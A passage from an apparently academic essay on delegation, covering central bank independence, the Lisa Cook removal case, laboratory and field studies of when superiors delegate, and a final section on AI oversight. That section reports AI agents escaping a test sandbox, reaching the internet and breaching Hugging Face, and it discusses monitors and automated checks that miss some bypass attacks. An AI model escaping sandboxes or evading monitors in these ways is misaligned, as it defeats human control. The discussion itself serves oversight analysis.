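McCallum also made the best-known objection to this use of delegation. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he argued that contracts between governments and central banks do not remove the temptation to create surprise inflation but "merely relocate it". If the government can cancel the contract after people have agreed on wages, people will expect it to. He repeated in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence* that the problem applies to the government and the bank together.

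Delegation moves the temptation, as McCallum said, and the objection is right if the government loses nothing by taking the decision back. But even a small loss makes a difference. In the Barro-Gordon example without shocks, suppose the government has told the bank to deliver inflation of x, and everyone expects x. The government would gain (1 − x/2)² by taking over and surprising people. At x = 0 this gain is 1, so a promise of zero inflation is credible if the government would lose 1 or more by reversing the delegation. If it would lose only 0.25, the lowest credible inflation rate is 1%, and the loss under that target is 2.5 instead of 4.

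Delay can protect the promise even if reversing it has no other drawback for the government. The government gains only by surprising people who have already agreed on wages. If wage agreements last a year and changing the law takes longer, firms and unions will see the change coming and agree on higher wages before it happens. Making the change public helps for the same reason.

Shocks weaken the protection. If people expect zero inflation from a banker who cares only about inflation, the government would gain 4 by overruling him in a bad year, but only about 1.4 by overruling the banker whose w is 3. A government that loses only a moderate amount by taking the decision back therefore has another reason to avoid the most extreme candidate, because he is the one it would want to overrule first.

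McCallum also denied that a central bank must create too much inflation just because nothing binds it. It could respond to every shock and still keep inflation at zero on average, as under the best rule in the table. A government that sets inflation every year has some reason to do this. Without shocks, it gains 1 by surprising people once, but if they expect 2% from then on, it loses 2 in every later year. The director had the same kind of reason to keep her promise not to overrule her manager. This reason is weaker for a government that expects to lose the next election, because someone else will be in office in most of those later years.

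McCallum bases his own argument for independence on politicians' impatience. When a central bank cuts interest rates, output and employment start to rise within two or three months, but inflation follows only after one or two years. A politician with an election in six months sees mostly the benefits. This argument does not depend on surprise, so a slow and public reversal protects less against an impatient government than the Barro-Gordon model implies.

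### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

A dispute over the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has tested how hard such a reversal is. The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump became the first president to try to fire one, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. Cook denied the allegations and sued. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports the case alongside Trump's complaint that the bank has political reasons for refusing to lower interest rates. In a statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), Cook called the allegations a pretext for removing her because she would not bow to political pressure.

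In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Cook could stay in office as a governor while her case continued. The majority gave much the same reason for an independent central bank as the economists do. It recalled that Congress set up the country's first national bank during the Revolutionary War, after printing so much money that its currency was almost worthless, because it realised it had to "tie its own hands". The majority also thought that the appearance of independence mattered as well as the fact. If any alleged misstep could justify removal, a governor would have the threat of removal in mind whenever she voted. Judges therefore have to ask whether the alleged cause really makes her unfit for the post or whether the President is trying to get a "more congenial" replacement. In the terms used here, the President may not use the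 power of removal to apply the ally principle.

On the same day, the Court let the President dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will. WTOP News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that the justices abandoned a 1935 decision that had protected such officials. American law now treats these agencies much more like Majone's agents and the central bank like a trustee. Justice Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

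Congress delegated monetary policy, but the President tried to remove Cook, so the case bears on McCallum's objection in two ways. The delegation has held against the President so far, but Congress could still undo it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that any change in the scheme "must come from Congress, not the courts", as Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) reports. The options listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) include abolishing the "for cause" protection, defining the permitted causes and deciding that a governor needs no hearing. Any of these would take a public vote and probably months of debate, which is the kind of obstacle the reply to McCallum relies on.

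A public reversal does not always hurt the politician who makes it, however. In 1832, President Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the charter of the Second Bank of the United States. He publicly attacked the bank for favoring the rich and easily won re-election. The bank's charter was due to expire, so he could end the delegation by blocking its renewal. The Federal Reserve is better protected because its opponents would have to pass a law to end its delegation.

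The Court decided Cook's case on the narrow ground that the President had not given her notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it. It did not decide whether he has cause to remove her. In October 2026 Trump set up a committee to investigate the allegations and hold a hearing at the White House, originally on 5 November. Early that month, both sides asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026). *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), an article on a German investment website, reports that by 23 November the hearing was set for 14 December. Cook was still in office and had just called for further interest rate increases.

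The attempt to remove her has already lasted longer than a typical one-year wage agreement, and it has happened in public. Even if Trump succeeds, he will replace only one vote among several. He appointed a new chairman, Kevin Warsh, in May, and under Warsh the committee that sets interest rates raised them in September. This suggests that the bank's independence depends partly on how many people share the decision. But Cook's protection also depended on a single vote in the Supreme Court, and the long dispute may influence other governors in ways nobody can observe.

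The hearing has led to its own dispute over recusal. Cook's lawyer objects that one of the committee's three members, Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the President, has prejudged the case. The lawyer says in CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* that Cook has "no legal obligation" to appear. The White House calls the process fair. Replacing Hassett would not fully answer the objection, because the committee only reports to Trump on whether there is cause. Trump has not delegated the decision, and he announced his own answer in August 2025.

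## What experiments and field studies show about when superiors delegate

When a chain lets its branch managers set prices, an outsider cannot easily tell why. The managers may know more than head office, they may work harder when they can decide for themselves, or the chain may be following an old habit. Researchers can sometimes separate these reasons by studying a change that would affect delegation or its results under one explanation but not another. If head office delegates because it lacks knowledge, it should make more of the decisions itself once questioning the branches becomes easier. If it delegates to encourage initiative, the managers should work harder once the decision is theirs, even where head office is often well informed.

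Laboratory experiments give the cleanest comparisons because the experimenter controls what people can find out, what they can earn and whether a principal can reclaim a decision after delegating it.

### Principals who keep decisions they would gain by delegating

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model of initiative into a card game for paid volunteers, most of them students in Zurich. A principal and an agent saw the same 36 cards. One was face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite and paid her 40, another was the agent's favourite and paid him 40, and the other 33 paid nothing. Each player chose a search effort from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance of learning every card's value. An effort of 100 cost 25 points, but an effort of 5 cost only 0.06. The player without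 the right to decide could then recommend a card, and the player with that right picked one.

Before anyone searched, the principal could give the agent the right to pick, and she could not take it back. The two players had the same search costs, so her only reason to delegate was its effect on how hard each of them would search. They also changed partners at random after every round, so they could not form a relational contract.

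The researchers varied what each player earned from the other's favourite card. A principal who earned 20 points from the agent's favourite should have kept the decision, while one who earned 35 should have delegated it.

| Principal's points from the agent's favourite | Agent's points from the principal's favourite | Best choice in theory | How often principals delegated | Principal's average points if she kept the decision | If she delegated |
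|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Keep | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | Keep | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Delegate | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Delegate | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Principals delegated more than twice as often when the agent's aims were close to theirs, as the theory predicts. Even then, they usually kept the decision, although those who delegated earned 30% or 45% more, a pattern economists call under-delegation.

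The principals who delegated may have differed from the others, so the gap in earnings could exaggerate what the others lost by keeping control. To allow for this, Fehr and colleagues used each principal's own guess about how hard the agent would search. Judged by those guesses, 68% of the decisions to keep control in the third row of the table, and 92% of those in the fourth, lowered the principal's expected earnings. Inexperience explains only part of this reluctance to delegate. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half of the rounds.

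In other respects the players behaved much as Aghion and Tirole assumed. Principals who had kept the decision always chose their own favourite if they knew the cards, and rubber-stamped the agent's recommendation 94% of the time if they didn't.

Authority affected effort even more than the model predicts. Players with the right to decide searched harder than was worthwhile. Players without it chose zero effort at least a quarter of the time in every version, and about half the time in some, even though a small effort cost almost nothing. This strongly supports the claim that people try less when they expect to be overruled, at least among strangers who have no reason to hold back from overruling each other.

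#### The dislike of being overruled

Principals avoided delegating even though it paid well, and Fehr and colleagues found a clue to why in what principals did after delegating. Sometimes the principal had found nothing, and the agent chose his favourite card. Other times she had found her own favourite too, but the agent still chose his. She earned the same from the agent's card in both cases, but she was less likely to delegate again after being overruled.

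They then ran a version in which the player without the right to decide could neither search nor recommend. A principal who delegated never found out which card she would have picked. Principals delegated 67% of the time, compared with 41% in a similar version where the agent could overrule them. Yet delegating was more profitable in the version with overruling.

Fehr and colleagues favour regret as the explanation. A principal who has seen her best card knows what she gave up by delegating, and one who expects to regret this may refuse to delegate. Principals who turned down more gambles in a separate task also delegated less, which fits the explanation, though people turn down gambles for many reasons. If regret is the cause, staying away from the details would make it easier for a superior who has delegated to keep delegating. The overloaded director in the earlier example would then also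 avoid seeing the better sidelines she had missed.

### What people give up to keep a decision

A principal may keep a decision because she enjoys making it, but also because she distrusts the agent or dislikes risk. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to remove these other motives. Whoever held the decision chose one of two projects and a level of effort, which set the project's percentage chance of success. Each principal stated the lowest effort at which she would let an agent decide. The agent had already chosen his effort without knowing her minimum, and the decision passed to him if his effort met it.

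In one of the ten games, a success paid the principal 220 points if she had chosen her preferred project and 190 if the agent had chosen his. A failure paid her 100. If she kept the decision and made an effort of 60, which cost her 36 points, she earned 136 on average. She also earned 136 on average if she delegated and the agent made an effort of 40, because he paid for the effort himself. A principal who cared only about her average earnings should have delegated to any agent willing to make an effort of at least 40. If she instead required an effort of 65, she was asking for an average of 158.5 points to give up the decision, and the extra 22.5 points measured how much she valued the decision itself.

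Most people don't value a gamble at exactly its average payoff, so later in the session each principal put a price on the two gambles her choices had produced: the one she faced if she kept the decision and the one she had demanded for giving it up. Nobody told her where the gambles came from. If she had cared only about money and risk, the two prices should have been equal. On average, the 69 principals priced the gamble they had demanded for giving up the decision 16.7% higher.

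The average was positive in all ten games and for 83% of the principals. When the experimenters doubled all the payoffs, the value of the decision roughly doubled. This value may therefore matter for large decisions as well as small ones, though even the doubled stakes were far below those of a real investment.

The principals valued making the decision more when the agent's interests were closer to theirs, which counts against a taste for power as the explanation. They valued it even in games where both projects paid everyone the same, so they had nothing to impose on the agent. Bartling and colleagues could not separate the pleasure of deciding from the discomfort of depending on somebody else's decision.

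If agents also like deciding for its own sake, they may give up even more pay for the right to do it. But in *Delegation and motivation*, Angst and Borowiecki (2013) ran a different game with 130 participants and found that agents tended to see a decision as a burden rather than welcome it. They also found no support for the hypothesis that people work harder after someone else has given them a choice. The results may differ from those of the card game because the right to pick a card let the agent get something he wanted. Delegating a tedious or unpopular decision probably won't motivate anyone, and staff may suspect that their manager wants to avoid the blame.

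### Procurement officers in Pakistan

Governments worry that the officers who buy their supplies will overpay a friend or accept a bribe, so they appoint monitors to check each purchase. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* that the monitors are also agents with their own aims. Whether the officer or the monitor should have more authority depends on whose aims are closer to the government's.

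To test this, Bandiera and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The experiment shifted some authority from monitors to officers and introduced financial rewards for good performance. The added authority alone lowered prices by 9% without lowering quality, so the same budget could buy about 10% more.

The monitors' behavior explains much of this result. According to Bandiera and colleagues, autonomy lowered prices more where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Officers with more autonomy spent more time on procurement, but the extra time lowered prices only where monitors caused delays. Performance pay had little effect overall and worked only where the monitor did not delay approvals.

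The officers' freedom probably helped only under slow monitors because a slow monitor stops an officer from making good use of what he knows. A supplier who may wait months for his money will probably ask for a higher price, however hard the officer searches. For the same reason, a bonus for low prices is of little use to an officer whose purchases depend on someone else's signature. If the officers had simply known more about local suppliers than the monitors did, their freedom should have helped under prompt monitors too. Initiative alone does not explain the pattern either, because extra effort paid off only in some places.

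The experimenters did not choose which districts had slow monitors, so these districts may differ in other ways that made autonomy more useful. The trial also differs from most of the models, in which a superior chooses between deciding for herself and delegating. The government had already delegated the purchases and was choosing how to divide authority over them between two officials. The result is therefore good evidence that a check can do more harm than the misconduct it is meant to prevent, but weaker evidence about a superior who checks her own subordinate's work and bears the loss if she is slow.

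VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the trial, adds that greater freedom might attract dishonest people to the job over time but might also improve supervision. The article suggests fewer checks before a purchase and rigorous audits afterwards. This is a form of contingent delegation, and it fails if nobody carries out the audits.

### What happens when it becomes easier to ask

In the earlier refund example, better training left more decisions with the branch managers, while a video link to the director moved some decisions up to her. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2014) looked for the same two effects in data on American and European manufacturers.

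One study separated technologies that firms often count together. Enterprise resource planning software gives a plant manager up-to-date figures on stock, costs and orders, while an internal data network mainly makes it easier for people in different places to communicate. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms that used planning software, and production workers had more in firms that used computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with internal networks.

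This is some of the best evidence that firms delegate for lack of ability. A head office that delegates only because it lacks information, or the time to collect it, has a reason to take decisions back when communication improves, whereas a government that leaves interest rates to a central bank because nobody would trust its own choice does not. Jensen and Meckling's examples left open whether better information moves decisions toward the top or the bottom of a firm. In these manufacturers, planning software seems to have moved them toward the plants.

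Firms choose their own technology, however, and a company that has already decided to centralise may install a network for that purpose. Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for this by using differences that firms did not choose, such as their distance from the German town where the leading planning software originated and the effect of national regulation on telecommunications prices. This makes the causal claim more credible, but a superior who simply likes to decide would also use a network to take decisions back, since it makes interfering easier.

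It is also hard to measure who decides. Surveys of this sort record, for example, how much a plant manager may spend on equipment without head office approval. This limit describes his formal authority, but head office may approve his larger proposals without scrutiny, so a plant may look centralised in the data while its manager has a good deal of real authority. The opposite error is also possible, because a manager with a generous spending limit may consult his superior before using it.

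### Delegation in a recession

*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom, Brian Lucking, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, 2021) compares two predictions about which firms do better in a crisis. Firms that decide at the top might do better because somebody has to choose which plants to close, and plant managers rarely volunteer their own. Firms that delegate might do better because, when markets change quickly, last year's figures become a poor guide and local knowledge is worth more. The paper uses surveys of firms in ten developed countries and official data on American factories to examine how firms fared after the financial crisis of 2008.

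Firms that had given their plant managers more power before the crisis did better than centralised firms in the industries the recession hit hardest. They also did better where there were other signs of turbulence, such as faster product turnover or more volatile share prices. This fits the garden furniture example, in which the director had more to gain from delegating when she was less sure what the branch needed.

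The researchers measured delegation before the recession, so firms cannot have adopted it in response to their later success. But firms that delegated may also have had more capable plant managers, who would have coped better under any arrangement. Comparing industries reduces this problem, since capable managers should help in calm industries too, but does not remove it if good managers matter most in bad times. Managers who expected to have their way may also have tried harder to find out what customers still wanted, and the study cannot separate the effect of that effort from the effect of what they already knew.

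### Superiors who like power

The laboratory results suggest a different account of real organisations, in which superiors keep decisions because they enjoy making them. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models the consequences. In the model, no contract can force a manager to delegate, so the owner can only choose which managers to have.

Suppose the hardware chain puts a regional manager above its branches. A branch manager who sets a discount knows his own customers but ignores the sales he takes from the next branch, which costs the chain £4,000 on average. The regional manager finds out the facts 30% of the time and then makes the best possible decision. Otherwise, her mistakes cost £10,000.

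If the regional manager delegates whenever she is uninformed, the chain's average loss is £2,800, compared with £4,000 without her, ignoring her salary. Suppose she would sacrifice up to £7,000 of the chain's profit for the satisfaction of deciding. She then keeps even the decisions she doesn't understand, because keeping one costs the chain only £6,000 more than delegating it. The average loss rises to £7,000, and the chain would be better off without her. A manager who likes power this much is worth having only if she knows the facts at least 60% of the time.

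The model also reverses a standard result, implied by Dessein's earlier work, that a superior should delegate less as the conflict with her agent grows. Suppose the regional manager values deciding at £5,000. At first she delegates when uninformed, because keeping the decision would cost the chain £6,000 more than delegating it. Then the branches begin to compete harder for one another's customers, and the loss when a branch decides rises from £4,000 to £5,500. Keeping the decision now costs the chain only £4,500 more than delegating it, so she keeps it, and the chain's average loss under her is £7,000. The owner should remove her and let the branches decide, even though they have become more biased. The regional manager becomes worth having again only if the loss from the branches' decisions rises above £7,000.

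Dessein and Holden find that the temptation to hoard decisions tends to be strongest at the top, even if everyone likes power equally. Suppose a chief executive sits above the regional manager and the branch. An uninformed decision by the chief executive costs the company £10,000, a decision by the branch costs it £8,000, and a decision by an informed regional manager costs it £2,000. The regional manager knows the facts half the time and otherwise passes the decision to the branch, so delegating to her costs the company £5,000 on average, which saves it £5,000. The regional manager cares only about her region, which loses just £2,000 when a branch decides, £8,000 less than when she decides uninformed. If both of them value deciding at £6,000, the regional manager delegates when she is uninformed and the chief executive does not.

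A firm may do better without a chief executive like this. If she knows the facts 40% of the time, the average loss under her is £6,000, compared with £5,000 if the regions ran themselves. Dessein and Holden see this as an answer to Williamson's question about why large firms cannot intervene only when it helps. Baker and colleagues traced the problem to broken promises, but here it arises because the superior gains personally from deciding, whether or not she knows the facts.

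The evidence that this explains how actual firms behave is indirect. Dessein and Holden cite a correlation of 0.8 across countries between the autonomy of plant managers and an index of attitudes to hierarchy drawn from a survey of IBM staff. They also note that firms in developing countries tend to be both smaller and more centralised, as the model predicts if managers there value power more. But countries that differ in their attitudes to hierarchy also differ in many other ways. An owner who cannot rely on the courts to recover stolen money has a good reason to sign every cheque himself, and his behaviour would look the same as that of an owner who does so because he enjoys it.

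Laboratory experiments also can't show how many managers hold on to decisions because they like power. Dessein and Holden suspect that the people who most want power work hardest to reach senior positions, in which case experiments on students would understate the problem. Competition might instead push out managers who lose money by hoarding decisions, but Dessein and Holden doubt it would do so reliably, because a liking for power is hard to observe and such managers are sometimes worth having.

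The model also affects how researchers should interpret surveys of delegation. Comparisons of autonomy often adjust for a firm's size and number of management layers. If owners respond to power-hungry managers by keeping firms small and removing layers, this adjustment hides part of those managers' effect on autonomy. A branch manager in a small, flat firm may have a lot of freedom because the owner removed a superior who refused to delegate. Researchers who record only his present freedom will count the firm as one where superiors delegate willingly.

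## AI systems that know more or act faster than the people in charge

A manager may be less able than an AI system to make a decision, either because she knows less or because she acts more slowly. Software trained on many past cases may pick up patterns that no manager has noticed, and it can act before she has opened the first message about a problem. These advantages don't settle whether she should let it decide, because she may know things that aren't in its data, and it may quickly do something she would have forbidden.

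### People who may overrule a system

Some of the early evidence comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers but let managers hire against its recommendations. An earlier version of the paper reports that workers stayed about 15% longer once a location had the test. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more often made worse hires on average.

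The managers had information that the test lacked, since they could meet the applicants and knew who else worked on the shift. The test drew on how similar applicants had done elsewhere, which no single manager could observe. If managers had overruled the test only when their knowledge justified it, those who overruled it most should have made better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often made exceptions out of bias or by mistake. Some exceptions may still have been right, and managers care about more than how long a worker stays.

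The right to overrule a good system is hard to use well. Suppose a system picks the better of two options 90% of the time, and following wrong advice does as much harm as rejecting right advice. Because right advice is nine times as common, a manager does better than the system alone only if she rejects wrong advice at more than nine times the rate she rejects right advice. If she rejects 5% of the right advice, she has to catch more than 45% of the mistakes. With a system that is right 99% of the time, a manager who rejects even 1% of the right advice has to catch 99% of the mistakes to break even. She can catch fewer if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

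People often seem to fall short of this standard. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two arrangements using 10 datasets, including medical diagnoses and judgements about misinformation. In one, a person saw the AI's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. In the other, the person and the AI judged each case separately. Separate judgements gave more accurate decisions in all 10 datasets, and in almost all cases where the AI also explained its answer. Berger and colleagues argue that this is because people cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough.

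Having people judge separately from the system can help even when they are less accurate than it is. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, each of two managers is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the system and the first manager agree, the firm follows their answer. Otherwise, the second manager decides without knowing which answer came from the system. The firm is then right 92.8% of the time and needs the second manager in only 26% of cases.

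This advantage shrinks if everyone relies on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. Suppose the sales director of the hardware chain thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that a new heat pump will sell well. Strong orders at a trade fair are four times as likely if the pump will sell well as if it won't, so after a strong fair she should think the odds are even. If the software used the same orders to reach even odds, its forecast should not change her mind. But if she counts the fair twice, she arrives at odds of 4 to 1 and buys far too many pumps. In the model, people who make this mistake still gain from seeing the AI's recommendation when it overlaps little with what they already know, but as the AI improves, it eventually does better alone.

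A branch manager may still know something that no sales record contains, for example that the council will close the road outside his shop in June. He could type this into the software, but as with the sticking warehouse gate, he would first have to realise it mattered. None of the comparisons above measures how often such facts turn up in ordinary work. Evidence from decisions with real consequences is also scarce. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes what it calls the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessments in judges' decisions.

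### Trusting a system with one decision or with all of them

The garden furniture example assumed that the director knew the manager's bias. With an AI system, she may be unsure what it is aiming for and how much it knows. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when delegation is still sensible, considering how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options open to it.

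How much a principal must trust an agent depends on how much she delegates. Before she hands over every possible decision to an agent that shares her aims, she needs "total trust" in its beliefs. This means that for every quantity and every t, if she learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least t, she must expect that too. If their aims may differ, she must also agree with how the agent ranks any two acts once she learns what it believes and wants. Almost no adviser, human or artificial, meets this condition.

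A principal can reasonably delegate a particular decision to an agent she does not totally trust. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a forecaster gives rain either a 60% or a 40% chance, but he is much too cautious. It always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. The principal, who thinks rain is as likely as not, will be offered a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. She loses nothing by letting him decide whether to buy it. At 50p he buys only when it will rain, and at 90p he never buys, but without his forecast she wouldn't either. Yet she does not totally trust him, because if she heard him say 60%, she would gladly pay 90p.

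In another example, Bob has better information than Alice but different aims. Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, and by herself she always opens it and earns 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before he decides. If he had the same aims as Alice, she would earn 2.33 on average by letting him choose. But he values the contents of an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he opens some bad boxes and leaves some good ones shut. Alice then earns only about 1.92, so she should keep the decision. Herrmann and colleagues report a wider gap under their scoring rule, partly because their printed total leaves out two of Bob's successes, but they reach the same conclusion.

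A delegate's access to more options can outweigh such a difference. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about everything, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to those three and two better ones. If each gets a random box from those they can access, she earns 0.67 on average by acting herself and 1.90 by delegating to him, so she gains from delegating if his fee is below 1.23. But more access can also increase the harm a delegate does. Software that can send payments as well as draft them can save the director more time, but it can also lose her more money.

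Herrmann and colleagues did not test their framework on AI systems. To use it, a principal has to estimate how likely the agent is to have each possible set of aims, which may be what she knows least about in a new system. The framework supports the common practice of giving an agent discretion over some matters and not others, and it explains why good results on stock orders are no reason to let the agent set the staff rota.

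### When waiting gives up the decision

A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres in 30 seconds, so an officer who takes about a minute to identify it cannot decide in time whether to shoot it down. The heatwave model leads to the same conclusion. With alpha at 0.5 and the truth emerging at a rate of once a minute, a superior should approve proposals unchecked whenever a minute or less remains.

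But that model assumes an unchecked proposal does some good on average. An air defence system can destroy the wrong aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. Commanders therefore have to set limits beforehand, as Eisenhower did with nuclear weapons. They have to decide when the automatic mode may be on, over which area and against what kind of target.

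In trading, people are too slow to make some decisions but not others. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent a flood of unintended orders that cost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. A person could not have approved each order, because the price would have moved before they answered. But a person did have time to decide whether the firm should keep trading, at least once somebody understood what was going wrong. An automatic halt at a fixed loss would have given them more time to decide.

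Cyber defence usually leaves more room for correction, because reconnecting a computer is easier than undoing a trade. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an incident in September 2026 in which a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. An agent that acts once a second can take more than a thousand actions in those 18 minutes. If the monitor can also pause the run by itself, a false alarm wastes a little training time. This is contingent delegation in which the software makes only the easily reversed decision to pause, and a person decides what happens next.

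OpenAI also ran its new monitoring on the records of a July attack, in which its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have given a human team time to act. But OpenAI already knew about the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar one.

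### When output outruns review

A superior who has time to check one piece of work may not have time to check all of it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are code changes that a developer proposes and colleagues normally review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The paper's main estimate is that AI accounts for an increase to 1.46 times the earlier level, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it.

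The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but this looks like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, who keeps the right to refuse but has less and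 less time to use it.

The company did not obviously suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost reviews had caught few problems, or the automated reviews replaced them well enough. The damage may also take longer to appear, since He and colleagues' measures miss many defects and don't cover how hard the code will be to maintain. Developers also learn about one another's code by reviewing it. If they read less of it, they will be less able to judge the next change, so delegating because they lack ability can reduce their ability further.

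Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for most of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

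AI-written code may also take longer to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. If review time rises in proportion, a team that could only just review all its code will be able to review about 45% of it once its output doubles. The team then has to choose what to review, as the director did when she left refunds to the branches and kept the injury claims.

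### Approvals that nobody reads

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users approve without reading.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

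The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those, so keeping the testers as a second check would have helped very little. A law or company rule that requires a person to approve each action could therefore provide hardly any protection.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so real users may be more careful. Even after improvements, the check missed 7% of a set of attacks that an outside company had designed to get past it, so it is not reliable against a determined opponent. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

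The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, a much higher rate than for commands. A plan arrives once and concerns what the user wants, about which she has better information than the software, whereas a command may be the fortieth that day and concern a technical detail. A superior with limited attention might therefore do best to judge plans herself and leave individual commands to an automated check.

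Many users stop requiring AI agents to ask permission. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share was over 40% by about 750 sessions. Anthropic describes this as a gradual build-up of trust, but users could also be tired of approving requests, which would look the same in the data.

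### Who chooses the options

A director who reads every proposal she receives can still lose control if software decides which ones reach her. Suppose she must choose one of 100 suppliers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her. If she looked at all of them, the best would be worth about 99 on average. If software shows her only three, picked for reasons unrelated to hers, the best of those will be worth 75 on average. She still makes the final choice, but she never learns what she missed. If two of the three are obviously hopeless, the software has in effect chosen for her.

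Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system can gain real authority by setting the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal right to sign. Park adds that the organisation does not fully control the system, because the vendor's training has already limited which recommendations the organisation can get by changing the system's instructions. Park calls the recommendations that remain possible the "behavioural feasible set".

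Park's experiments test these limits rather than the loss of authority. Park put 20 business dilemmas to four language models, 50 times each under neutral conditions and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure. In one dilemma, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and has to decide whether to halt production. The pressure might be a warning that the company will soon go bankrupt. Park counted how often pressure shifted the majority of answers from the cautious option to the other one.

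| Model | Cases in which pressure reversed the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before the vendor trained it to follow instructions and values | 67% |
| Llama 3.1, after that training | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% |

The two versions of Llama give the clearest comparison because they differ only in this later training. The training also changed whose interests the model put first. When Park asked both versions to rank the parties affected by a decision, the earlier one put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. The later one put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time.

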